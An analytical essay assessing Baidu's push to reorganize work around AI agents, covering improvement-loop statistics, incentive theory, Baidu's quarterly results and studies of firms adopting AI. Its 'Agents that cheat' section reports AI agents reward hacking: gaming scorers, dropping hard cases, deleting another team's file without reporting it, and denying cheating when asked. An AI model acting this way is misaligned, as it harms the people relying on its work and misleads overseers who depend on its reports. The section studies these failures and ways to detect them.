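Laser cutting also suits a loop of measuring and repeating. At Haigao Laser (海高激光), several robot arms cut together, and technicians used to decide largely by hand which arm made each cut and in what order. Famou turns their experience and the production constraints into an algorithm that accounts for cutting time and collisions. 零态LT reports that the project has taken one workpiece through the whole process and is now testing more workpieces and batches. The first workpiece shows that the system can produce a workable schedule. Haigao would have to compare cutting times on a variety of jobs to show that the schedule is better than a technician's, and 零态LT gives no times.

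Internal audit is a much less obvious candidate for steady improvement. At Baidu, AI uses company documents and past cases to suggest what auditors should check and how. Auditors review the results, and their feedback becomes rules for later audits. Baidu says AI now runs 40% of its audit checks automatically.

That figure measures how much of the work AI does. A better measure would be the share of errors and fraud that the audits catch, but nobody knows how much they miss. Baidu could estimate that share by planting known errors, or by having auditors repeat a random sample of the automated checks by hand. Either test would use some of the labor that automation saved. Without one, the AI could learn to miss the same problems the auditors miss, because it learns from their feedback.

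### When the best score is luck

Scores contain random error, so a loop that always picks the highest-scoring version tends to pick one whose score was raised by chance. Suppose the retailer tests 20 equally good ways of answering complaints, sending each to 25 customers who rate the reply from 0 to 100. Every version has a true average of 70, but individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20. An average of 25 ratings then has a typical error of 20/√25, or 4 points.

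The highest of 20 such averages will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average. The retailer would see a score of about 77.5 and adopt a reply that is no better than the others. Testing more replies would increase the expected overestimate.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected best score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 20 | 77.5 | 70 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 83.0 | 70 |

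A chart of the best score so far would keep rising, just as Li's formula predicts, while customers were no happier than before.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, which checks the winner on cases that played no part in choosing it. The lucky reply would fall back to about 70. This is easy for van routes, since the retailer can set aside another 30 days of old orders. It is harder for complaints. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, the retailer would need about 1,600 customers for each of two versions, or 3,200 to check one change. The whole original test used 500. A small company may not get that many complaints in a year, in which case it can only use loops to look for large improvements.

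Held-out tests also reveal when programs have adapted to quirks of the test cases, which can happen even when scoring is exact. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from the contest problems on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems: their public scores had risen, but their private scores had not improved to match. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private test, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

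A held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the retailer checks 20 winners on the same set of old orders and keeps the best, it has used those orders to make its choice and needs new ones to test the result.

### Work that nobody counts

Even a perfectly accurate measure leaves something out. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) built the standard economic model of how this affects workers' effort. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays for results but can measure some tasks much better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a larger reward for a well-measured task draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

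In a simple version, a complaints clerk at the retailer works eight hours a day. The clerk can close five complaints an hour, each worth 40 yuan to the retailer, or follow up by calling customers back and telling the warehouse what keeps going wrong. The first hour of follow-up each day is worth 600 yuan, the second 400, the third 250 and the fourth 100, but nobody measures it.

Without a bonus, the clerk prefers to divide the day evenly between closing complaints and following up with customers. If the retailer pays b yuan for each complaint closed, moving s hours from following up to closing earns the clerk an extra 5 × b × s yuan. But the clerk dislikes neglecting customers, as much as losing 12.5 × s² yuan. The clerk therefore does best by moving s = b/5 hours, so each additional 5 yuan per complaint moves one more hour.

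| Bonus per complaint (yuan) | Hours closing | Hours following up | Complaints closed | Value to the retailer (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 2,150 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 25 | 2,250 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2,200 |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 35 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 1,600 |

The value column excludes pay because the retailer can adjust the basic salary to offset the bonus. A small bonus raises the value of the clerk's work a little. The largest bonus doubles the number of complaints closed but makes the work worth about a quarter less than with no bonus. A manager who sees only the fourth column would miss this loss and judge the loop the most successful in the company.

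Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the more valuable the unmeasured work is, the weaker the reward for the measured work should be, and that sometimes a fixed salary is best. A loop run by AI agents makes the problem worse because its automatic selection step has no equivalent of the clerk's dislike of neglecting customers, which limited the damage. If the only score is complaints closed, the search favors whichever version closes the most, even if customers hate it. Baidu advertises Famou 3.0 as optimizing the customer's final business indicator. That is better than optimizing a minor step, but the customer still has to choose an indicator that leaves out nothing important.

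Defenders of loops would add more measures. The retailer could count customers who complain again within 30 days, which captures much of the value of following up. Feedback would be slower, though. The number of complaints closed is known the same evening, while a 30-day measure allows only about 12 rounds a year if each round has to wait for the last. Someone also has to decide how many extra closed complaints would make up for one repeat complaint, and managers will disagree. *The FM Agent* describes evaluators that combine several scores with a language model's judgment of quality. The search then takes more into account, but it can also adapt to the judging model's biases.

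Holmström and Milgrom also suggested grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure, so that one employee does the easily measured work for a strong reward and another does the rest for a salary. This remedy conflicts with Li's first principle, because someone who carries a task from start to finish does both kinds of work, and a strong reward for results does the most harm when one person does both.

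### Agents that cheat

An agent may also raise the score without doing the work. For example, an agent told to shorten the retailer's routes could leave the most distant orders out of the plan. Researchers call this reward hacking. The AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It measures how often agents reward hack across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks.

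*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes in its definition of cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

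Cheating rates differ greatly between models. The last column of the table assumes that a loop makes 20 independent attempts per round, each with the same chance of cheating as in Gray Swan's tests.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 81% |
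| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99% |

A cheating rate of 0.8% may be harmless for a single task, but over ten rounds of 20 attempts, even the most honest model in the table would have about an 80% chance of cheating at least once. A loop keeps the highest-scoring attempt, and a cheat often scores higher than honest work, so the loop could keep the cheat. Models with open weights, which companies can run themselves, may carry more risk. Those from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

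Storing lessons can spread cheating among AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their earlier record had been empty.

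This makes the last step of a loop harder to design. Pelleriti and colleagues found that agents waste time repeating past failures when they can't see them. But agents that can see a failed cheat may copy it. The retailer could let agents read about honest failures and keep cheats in a separate log for people. Someone would then have to separate the two, and an agent may still discover the same cheat by itself.

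Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not enough. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Without a warning, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so the score overstated their ability by more than half. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Asking agents afterward whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

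A better safeguard is an evaluator that makes cheating difficult. When FM Agent wrote code to speed up AI chips, the Baidu team allowed a numerical error of only one part in 10,000, instead of the benchmark's one in 100. They also checked that the new code did not just call an existing software library. Experts have to spend time writing such rules, and the rules only block cheats that someone has thought of.

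Human review can catch others. Evaluators at the US standards agency NIST use an AI tool to find suspicious transcripts and have people confirm each case, though they warn that the tool may miss some. If a review takes ten minutes and the retailer's loop produces 2,000 versions a week, reading all of them would take more than 330 hours. Reading only the winner of each round of 20 would take about 17. But each round builds on the previous winner, so the loop has to wait for the reviewer every time, and a search that could have finished overnight takes a week.

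### Questioning the goal

A company can avoid all these failures and still pursue the wrong goal. In the 1970s, the organizational theorist Chris Argyris distinguished single-loop learning from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people correct their actions to meet a goal, much as a thermostat turns on the heat when a room gets too cold. In double-loop learning, they also question the goal, which is like checking whether the thermostat is set to the right temperature. Argyris thought most organizations were good at single-loop learning but poor at double-loop learning, because questioning a goal often means telling senior people they were wrong.

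Li's formula, as published, describes single-loop learning, in which a company first chooses a measure and then repeats the work to improve performance against it. With such a loop, the retailer might get better at calming customers whose sofas are late. But the loop would never lead it to stop promising five-day delivery on its website, even though the carriers usually need eight days. The sales department makes that decision, and it likes the promise because it wins orders.

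Working out the right goal can take much longer than searching for a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical research spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and revising what they asked for before they could guide it to valid solutions. They often learned from early results what they had forgotten to specify. An invalid answer is usually easy to recognize in mathematics, but a company that has calmed its customers very efficiently may not see any sign that it chose the wrong goal.

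Defenders of loops can reply that people should set the goals and review them regularly, and *The FM Agent* recommends a module through which experts can redirect a search while it runs. But changing the goal makes earlier and later scores impossible to compare. A manager whose loop is failing could also change the measure and start again from a baseline that makes the results look better. The retailer can make this harder by reporting the old and new measures together for several months. It can also leave the decision to change measures to someone whose bonus depends on neither measure and who has the authority to overrule the sales department.

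## What do Baidu's own figures show?

Li used Baidu's own numbers as evidence for the intelligent organization. 凤凰网科技's *李彦宏预言AI时代就业* (2026) reports that over the past year, the average number of agents active each day rose from 5,000 to 37,000, and the "effective tasks" they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million. Baidu has also set up 4,300 workspaces and stored more than 20,000 skills. 紫牛新闻 cites Chen Yang, the Baidu vice president who proposed the organizational harness, as saying that development output per person is up 40% and that more than two thirds of people in non-technical posts write code.

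Four days after the speech, Baidu published its results for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue had fallen by 1% and adjusted net profit by more than a third. The internal figures are good evidence that Baidu's staff use agents widely, but neither those figures nor the accounts can show whether reorganizing has helped the company.

### Agents, tasks and developers

| | A year earlier | November 2026 | Growth |
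|---|---|---|---|
| Agents active on an average day | 5,000 | 37,000 | 7.4-fold |
| Effective tasks a week | 84,000 | over 1,000,000 | 11.9-fold |
| Tasks a week per active agent | about 17 | about 27 | 1.6-fold |

Most of the growth in tasks came from having more agents. If each agent had kept doing 17 tasks a week, 37,000 agents would have completed about 620,000 tasks. In a company of 30,000 people, a million tasks a week would be about seven per employee each working day. If the tasks are substantial, agents have become a normal part of work at Baidu.

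How much these figures show depends on what Baidu counts. Li defines an active agent as one that does work on a given day, but the published accounts of the speech don't define an effective task. The word "effective" suggests that Baidu leaves out some failures. It might count only results that an employee accepted, or any task that finished without an error message.

The meaning of Baidu's million tasks a week could depend heavily on what it counts as a task. Its self-driving data team has an AI worker that looks for problems around the clock and finds them within five minutes. An agent that ran one check every five minutes would complete 2,016 checks a week. If each check counted as a task, about 500 such agents could produce a million tasks a week. That total would be far more impressive if Baidu counted only work that employees accepted and used.

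Chen's figure for developers is closer to a measure of results, and a 40% gain would be large, since ten developers would do the work of 14. But 紫牛新闻 gives neither the starting date nor the unit of output, such as lines of code or completed requests. The gain is also much smaller than the 12-fold rise in tasks, perhaps because many of the tasks are outside software development, replace only a few minutes of human work, or are things that nobody did before, such as checking a system every five minutes.

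The workspace and skill counts are running totals, so they show little about current use. The number of skills opened in the past month would be more informative. The share of non-technical staff who write code supports Li's first principle more directly, because it shows people working outside their old job descriptions. But someone who once wrote a short spreadsheet script may count as much as someone who built a tool that a whole department uses.

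### Are agents a better measure than tokens?

In a speech in May, Li proposed that companies count daily active agents (DAA) instead of tokens. He also urged developers to turn from foundation models (the large general models that other software builds on) to practical applications, according to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026).

The case against using tokens as a measure of work is strong. If the furniture retailer ranked its employees by token use on a leaderboard, a clerk could climb it by pasting a customer's entire order history into every question, while a colleague who found a way to do the same work with a tenth of the tokens would drop to the bottom. Companies that pushed for more token use in this way would have paid for waste, which fits Li's account in November of firms cutting back their budgets.

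DAA avoids this problem, since a longer question doesn't create another agent. But a company can also inflate a count of agents without meaning to. The retailer might replace one agent that handles a complaint with four that each do one step: look up the order, check the refund rules, draft a reply and update the record.

| | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents a day | 1 | 4 |
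| Tasks completed a day | 200 | 800 |
| Tasks per active agent | 200 | 200 |
| Tokens per complaint | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Complaints settled a day | 200 | 200 |

DAA and the number of tasks both quadruple, but the retailer doesn't settle more complaints than before. It also pays for more tokens, because each agent has to read the complaint again. The number of tasks per agent stays the same, so that ratio doesn't reveal the problem. There may be good technical reasons for the split, so the count can change with software design even if everyone is honest.

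A department could also inflate DAA on purpose by scheduling a hundred idle agents to write a one-line summary every morning. This would use far fewer tokens than moving up a leaderboard that ranks token use.

A company has more control over DAA than over daily active users, the metric that inspired it, because it decides how many agents to run, while users can leave and are limited in number. Li's prediction that DAA could pass 10 billion worldwide implies more active agents than people.

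Nothing suggests that Baidu has padded its numbers. DAA is probably a fair guide to how far agents have spread, as long as nobody's bonus depends on it, but it would become much less reliable if managers started to rank departments by it.

A better measure would count something the customer or the company wanted anyway, such as the number of complaints settled without a second call, per yuan spent on agents. Baidu has some results of this kind from customers. According to the sponsored article on 财新网, a pricing agent built on DuMate raised room revenue by 10% at a hotel group's pilot hotels. A good travel season could have had the same effect.

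Payments from outside customers are also harder to inflate than internal activity. Baidu's Qianfan platform rents out models and bills by the token. Its revenue from external customers' token use rose 1,159% from a year earlier in the third quarter, but the whole market was growing almost as fast. The research firm IDC, which the sponsored article cites, estimates that Chinese revenue from such services rose 889% in the first half of 2026. IDC ranks Baidu fourth in the language-model segment of the market.

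IDC also found that token use in China rose by only about 433% over the same period. Spending per token therefore rose by about 86%, perhaps because customers bought more video generation, which accounts for almost a third of the market. This matters for Li's argument because a company's token bill can rise quickly when it chooses more expensive kinds of AI, however well it is organized.

### What changed in the accounts

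The table shows Baidu's revenue by source, in billions of yuan. It leaves out smaller businesses and internal eliminations, so the rows don't add up to the total.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0% |
| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 2.4 | −15% |
| Traditional business | 12.5 | 9.4 | −24% |
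| iQiyi (video streaming) | 6.7 | 6.0 | −10% |
| Total | 31.2 | 30.8 | −1% |

The first three rows make up what Baidu calls its core AI business, which grew 37% to 13.2 billion yuan. Cloud infrastructure grew by 4 billion yuan, more than the core AI business as a whole. AI-native marketing covers products such as agents and digital humans for advertisers. Baidu appears to count it in advertising too, and advertising fell 22% to 11.9 billion yuan.

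A DoNews column argues that these results are validating the intelligent organization. It cites, among other evidence, the growth in cloud infrastructure and the AI business's 53% share of revenue excluding iQiyi. That share was 39% a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026). But part of the increase came from the decline of Baidu's traditional business. If that business had held steady, AI's share would have reached only about 47%.

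Cloud infrastructure is also a poor test of Li's idea. Within it, revenue from renting out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, grew 191%. This business depends mainly on how many chips Baidu has and how many customers want them, so it could grow quickly even in a company with a traditional hierarchy. The customers don't have to reorganize either, and many may be renting the chips to train models.

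Revenue from AI applications, which are closer to what Li recommends, didn't grow. 网易智能's *百度Q3报* (2026) reports that Famou now has customers in 25 of China's 41 industrial categories, though one customer is enough to add a category. In Baidu's defense, the quarter ended six weeks before the speech, and companies take time to buy new software. Prices may be falling too. According to the DoNews column, making one of Baidu's highly realistic digital humans costs about 80% less than in late 2025. If Baidu passes such savings on, it could deliver far more work for the same revenue.

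### Why profit fell

Baidu's reported profit makes the year look much better than it was. Net profit was 1.4 billion yuan, compared with a loss of 11.2 billion a year earlier, but the earlier quarter included a 16.2 billion write-down of long-lived assets, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss in Third Quarter*. Adjusted figures are easier to compare, and they fell. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) reports that adjusted net profit fell 36.5%, from 3.8 billion to 2.4 billion. Adjusted operating profit fell from 2.2 billion (Baidu, 2025) to 1.7 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026).

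On 17 November, the day after the results, Li said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI is a bubble if most companies that use it see no growth in profit, according to 财新网. Baidu uses AI more than most companies, and its adjusted profit fell, but one company's profit can fall for many reasons.

Baidu's advertising business is losing its audience. 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) reports that the Baidu app had 604 million monthly users in September, down from 708 million a year earlier. About 40 million of that drop came in the third quarter. Advertising revenue per monthly user fell 9%, from about 21.6 yuan to 19.7 yuan, while the number of users fell 15%. Some of the advertising appears outside the app, but the comparison suggests that the loss of users was the larger problem.

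Baidu blames a weak economy, stronger competition and its decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term revenue. On the last point, 快马财媒 says that fewer people click on advertisements when an AI answer appears above them. People can also take their questions elsewhere. ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September, while DuMate ranked tenth among AI apps.

We can't learn much from these figures about how Baidu organizes its work. Advertising revenue was already down 18% in the third quarter of 2025, when the company had far fewer agents. Faster teams might help Baidu build a better search product, but they can't easily stop people from switching to chatbots. They could even make advertising revenue fall sooner by bringing AI answers to more searches.

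The shift from advertising to cloud computing also lowers profit. Cloud computing requires chips, buildings and electricity, so Baidu keeps less of each yuan it takes in. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, fell from 41.2% to 35.4%. Dow Jones' *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bank had warned of such pressure before the results. However, Baidu told investors on its earnings call that cloud infrastructure had become more profitable and that it was recovering its investment sooner, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会：AI云基础设施的投资回收周期正在缩短* (2026).

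Changes this large could easily hide any gains from reorganizing. 快马财媒 says search advertising has long had a gross margin above 70%. At 70%, the 3.4 billion yuan fall in advertising revenue would have reduced gross profit by about 2.4 billion yuan, more than Baidu's adjusted operating profit for the quarter. Even if agents and better workflows had saved the company 500 million yuan, adjusted profit would still have fallen.

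The best sign of such savings is that Baidu's selling and administrative expenses fell by 17% and its research and development expenses by 7%. Gross profit dropped by 1.9 billion yuan but adjusted operating profit by only 0.5 billion, so lower spending seems to have made up for roughly three quarters of the fall in gross profit. Li's theory would predict this if agents had taken over a lot of office work. But a company under pressure could also achieve it by cutting marketing, freezing pay or reducing staff, and 快马财媒 describes it as an effort to protect profit. A breakdown of the savings, with the number of employees before and after, would help to separate these explanations.

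### Departures and a new chart for the cloud group

红星资本局 reports that Wu Tian, a Baidu vice president who had led foundation-model research since November 2025 and reported directly to Li, left for the machinery maker Sany shortly before the speech. Wu had been one of the main technical leaders of Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot. Baidu confirmed Wu's departure. Chinese media also reported that Liu Jing had left in early November. Liu led post-training for the ERNIE models, the stage that teaches a trained model to follow instructions and handle particular kinds of tasks.

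These departures test Li's claim that an organization's ability can't be poached. If Baidu has stored enough of what Wu and Liu knew, its next models should keep improving at about the same pace. It can store some of that knowledge in the ERNIE team's automated research system, which records successful and failed experiments so that future engineers can avoid repeating mistakes, such as a change that made a model 14% slower. But when a research leader leaves, a company may most miss their judgment about which line of research to pursue next, and a log of experiments doesn't supply that. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview appeared on 11 November, too soon after the departures to show whether they have slowed Baidu's progress.

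Baidu reorganized its cloud group at about the same time. 可 (2026), in *百度智能云事业群组调整业务归属 小度科技CEO李莹离职传闻不属实*, reports that Baidu divided the applications division's businesses among the group's infrastructure division, its agent division and a service center. The center was renamed, but the same person leads it and still reports to Shen Dou, who runs the group. 红星资本局 describes the changes as part of a flatter, smaller structure.

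Moving applications closer to the people who build agents or install them for customers may well reduce handovers. Yet this is a conventional reorganization, with divisions, heads and reporting lines, and is very different from a network of tasks. The change also makes Baidu's future results harder to interpret. If AI applications start to grow next year, the cause could be the new structure, better models, lower prices or Li's three principles.

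### Comparing departments

Baidu could learn more by comparing its own departments. Luo Yu, its head of organization and talent development, told the forum that the company was flattening its hierarchy, merging some jobs and running pilots of "AI-native" organizations. Much of Baidu presumably still works in the old way. But nearly all its employees have the assistant dodo, so departments that have reorganized should have access to some of the same tools as those that haven't.

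The 40% rise in development output can't show how much reorganizing contributed. If half of Baidu's developers worked in reorganized departments and both halves started with the same output per person, all three cases in the table would give an average gain of 40%.

| Effect of reorganizing | Gain with agents only | Gain with agents and reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Small | 35% | 45% |
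| Large | 10% | 70% |

In the first case, Baidu would not have needed to reorganize. In the last, a customer that bought the agents but kept its old structure would miss most of the benefit. Baidu may already have the data to determine which case is closest to correct.

A simple comparison could still mislead, because keen managers are likely to volunteer for pilots and Baidu may give those teams its best staff. The company could avoid this by randomly choosing which of the departments ready to reorganize go first. The others would keep their agents and serve as a comparison until their turn came. Baidu would need to choose the measures beforehand, such as the full cost of each finished request, including tokens, and the number of faults that customers find. It should also run the comparison for at least a year, since a department that has just merged five jobs into one may work more slowly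 at first.

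## Do companies that reorganize around AI gain more than those that only add tools?

Economists have compared companies in much the way Baidu could compare its departments. In the best experiment so far, startups that learned how other firms had reorganized around AI did much better than startups that got the same tools without those lessons. Li was addressing established companies, and the evidence on them is weaker and less encouraging.

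### What economists learned from computers

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used data on US firms to study three changes that often came together: adopting computers, reorganizing the workplace, and introducing new products and services. The reorganized workplaces gave workers broader responsibilities and more say in decisions, often in self-managing teams, an arrangement close to Li's first principle. They found that the three changes were complements, meaning each was worth more to a firm that also made the others.

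A company has to compare four cases to tell whether two changes are complements. Suppose the furniture retailer could introduce agents that check a customer's history, and could also let clerks approve refunds without asking a manager. The table gives its yearly profit in each case, in millions of yuan.

| | Managers approve refunds | Clerks approve refunds |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 10.0 | 9.8 |
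| Agents | 10.2 | 11.5 |

If clerks can approve refunds without a manager but have no AI agents, they approve too many bad ones, and the company loses 0.2 million. If the company adds agents but managers still approve every refund, customers wait as long as before, and the company gains only 0.2 million. Making both changes together adds 1.5 million, but a manager who tried each one alone would probably give up on both.

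Suppose instead that the new rule had raised profit to 11.3 million without any agents. A retailer that made both changes would still end up at 11.5 million, but almost all the gain would come from the rule, which it could have adopted years ago. Li's argument depends on the first set of numbers. Comparing only companies that changed nothing with companies that changed everything can't show which set is right.

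Bresnahan and colleagues studied firms with many different combinations, but the firms chose those combinations themselves. The study also focused mainly on which workers firms hired. A later paper on the same question, *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, notes that the study dealt with productivity only "more peripherally". In the 1999 version, Bresnahan and colleagues reported that managers thought computers increased workers' autonomy and the skills they needed.

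### When employees get an assistant and nothing else changes

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 7,137 employees of 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. The table shows its effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks.

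| | Average before | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −3.6 |
| Hours a week in video meetings | 5.2 | +0.2 (may be chance) |
| Documents finished a week | 0.76 | +0.07 (may be chance) |
| Days to finish a document with co-authors | 12 | −3 |

Time spent on email fell by 31%, but time spent in meetings didn't fall at all. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle their own email, while shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. They also considered whether AI had made meetings more useful, leading people to hold more of them and masking the time saved. If so, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but they hardly did.

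Regular users gained almost four hours a week of uninterrupted time but didn't finish noticeably more documents, which fits Li's complaint that individual gains don't reach the company. The quality of their work may have improved, but the experiment couldn't show this because it recorded how people used their time and not what they wrote.

The experiment didn't assign any firm to reorganize, so we can't tell from it whether reorganizing would have turned those hours into profit. The typical participant had only one close colleague with the assistant, so teams had little reason to change their meetings. Participants with more such colleagues didn't change their meetings either, but on average only 37% of their close colleagues had it.

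The firm where people worked predicted their use of the assistant better than anything else the researchers could measure. Participants at one firm used it in 6% of weeks on average, compared with 75% at another. Training or management could explain the difference, but the data don't include either.

Adding a tool can also disrupt work unintentionally. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that an AI assistant improved speed and customers' ratings but barely raised the share of problems that agents solved. The assistant disrupted the best agents' established way of working, and the quality of their service fell. A company that looked only at the average could miss that decline.

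### An experiment with 515 startups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) comes closest to testing Li's claim. In its experiment, 515 startups took part in a ten-week program, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. All of them received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their workflows, teams and business models around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

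| | Startups that studied reorganization, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of winning paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
| Staff sought | No change |

These effects are large for a few workshops. The researchers call the obstacle the "mapping problem". A company has to discover where in its work AI is useful, and most look only in obvious places such as customer-service chatbots. One startup built an automated process that sorted contracts, checked compliance and priced bids. The startup went from no revenue to $40,000 during the program without hiring technical staff. Another rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a chain of AI modules.

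Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a company that copies the method shouldn't expect its own revenue to double. Average revenue would also have been 1.9 times as high if nine startups in ten had earned the same as before and the tenth had earned ten times as much.

Much of the gain may not have come from reorganizing, because the additional uses were concentrated in product development and strategy. Some startups may have found better things to sell. Kim and Koning (2026) similarly found in *AI-Native Firms* that startups do knowledge work without large teams mainly by building AI into the product, rather than only adding AI tools to existing workflows. Li's three principles are almost entirely about how a company works rather than what it sells.

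The results also come from the startups' own weekly reports. In *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post drafted with AI, thinkingaides objects that the study counted completed tasks but didn't measure their quality or the number of mistakes. For example, one startup had replaced a part-time designer with AI, which may have saved money or produced bad designs. And a startup with a handful of people has few divisions between jobs to remove. Its founder can reorganize the whole company quickly, while the head of a bank has to persuade thousands of people who are good at working in the present system.

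*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 388 employees of a Fortune 500 retailer had the same AI tool and differed only in how they were told to use it. Pairs who had to follow a fixed procedure for using AI together produced worse documents than people who used it as they liked. Imposing a badly chosen procedure can therefore be worse than letting people decide for themselves how to use AI. This result supports Yang Yuanqing's advice to let staff experiment within limits more than it supports Li's warning against relying on change from below.

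### Why well-managed companies can mislead

Most evidence on established companies comes from comparing those that changed with those that didn't. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are well managed and increase their profit by 5% a year, and the other 50 increase theirs by 1%. Reorganizing has no effect on either group, but 40 of the well-managed companies do it, compared with 10 of the others. The companies that reorganized would still average 4.2% growth, compared with 1.8% for the rest, because more of them are well managed.

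| | Well managed | Badly managed | Average profit growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganized | 40 | 10 | 4.2% |
| Did not reorganize | 10 | 40 | 1.8% |

The companies that reorganized grow more than twice as fast as the others, although reorganizing did not help them. A consultant could present these figures to a client in good faith as proof that reorganizing works.

Researchers can adjust for the quality of management only if they can measure it, and they usually can't measure all of it. The same problem affects *AI-Native Firms*, which compared AI-based startups with others of the same age in the same industry. It found that the AI-based startups had 25% fewer employees, about 15% smaller shares of managers and of entry-level staff, and flatter hierarchies. Investors valued them about as highly as the others, or about a third more per employee. But talented founders may prefer both AI and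 small teams, and investors' enthusiasm for AI may have pushed up the valuations.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers fit Li's premise that tools alone achieve little, but light use could explain them equally well, since the executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

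Consulting firms report better results. In a McKinsey survey from November 2025, cited by Harvard's Belfer Center, 39% of companies said AI had added to operating profit, though for most of those it contributed less than 5% of that profit. Yotzov and colleagues recruited their respondents through central banks and similar institutions, checked who they were and aimed for a representative range of firms. Their figures are therefore probably a better guide to the ordinary company, while McKinsey's may better reflect firms already interested in AI.

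### What happened in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of established companies, but it covers an older kind of AI, such as cameras that spot defects and programs that predict when a machine will need repair. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau. Only about 23% of plants used any of this AI in 2021. The researchers measured how much each plant used and estimated in three ways the effect of using one standard deviation more.

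| Comparison | Change in total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, adjusted for size, industry, equipment, management and other technology | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having in-house expertise | about −44% |

The third estimate relies on plant managers' answers about what kept them from using AI. Plants that didn't report a lack of AI expertise used about 8% more AI. If expertise affects productivity only through AI use, the difference in productivity between the two groups can be used to estimate AI's effect. The resulting estimate, a 44% loss in productivity, applies to plants that were undecided about AI, roughly 3% of the sample. Many of them had too little digital data to use AI well, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen at a typical plant.

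Well-run plants adopt AI first, which would normally make AI look more useful than it is, so the losses are hard to explain by differences in management. Still, the claims in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* have become more modest. The abstract of an earlier version called its evidence "causal", while the December 2025 version says that the third method isn't meant to give definitive causal estimates.

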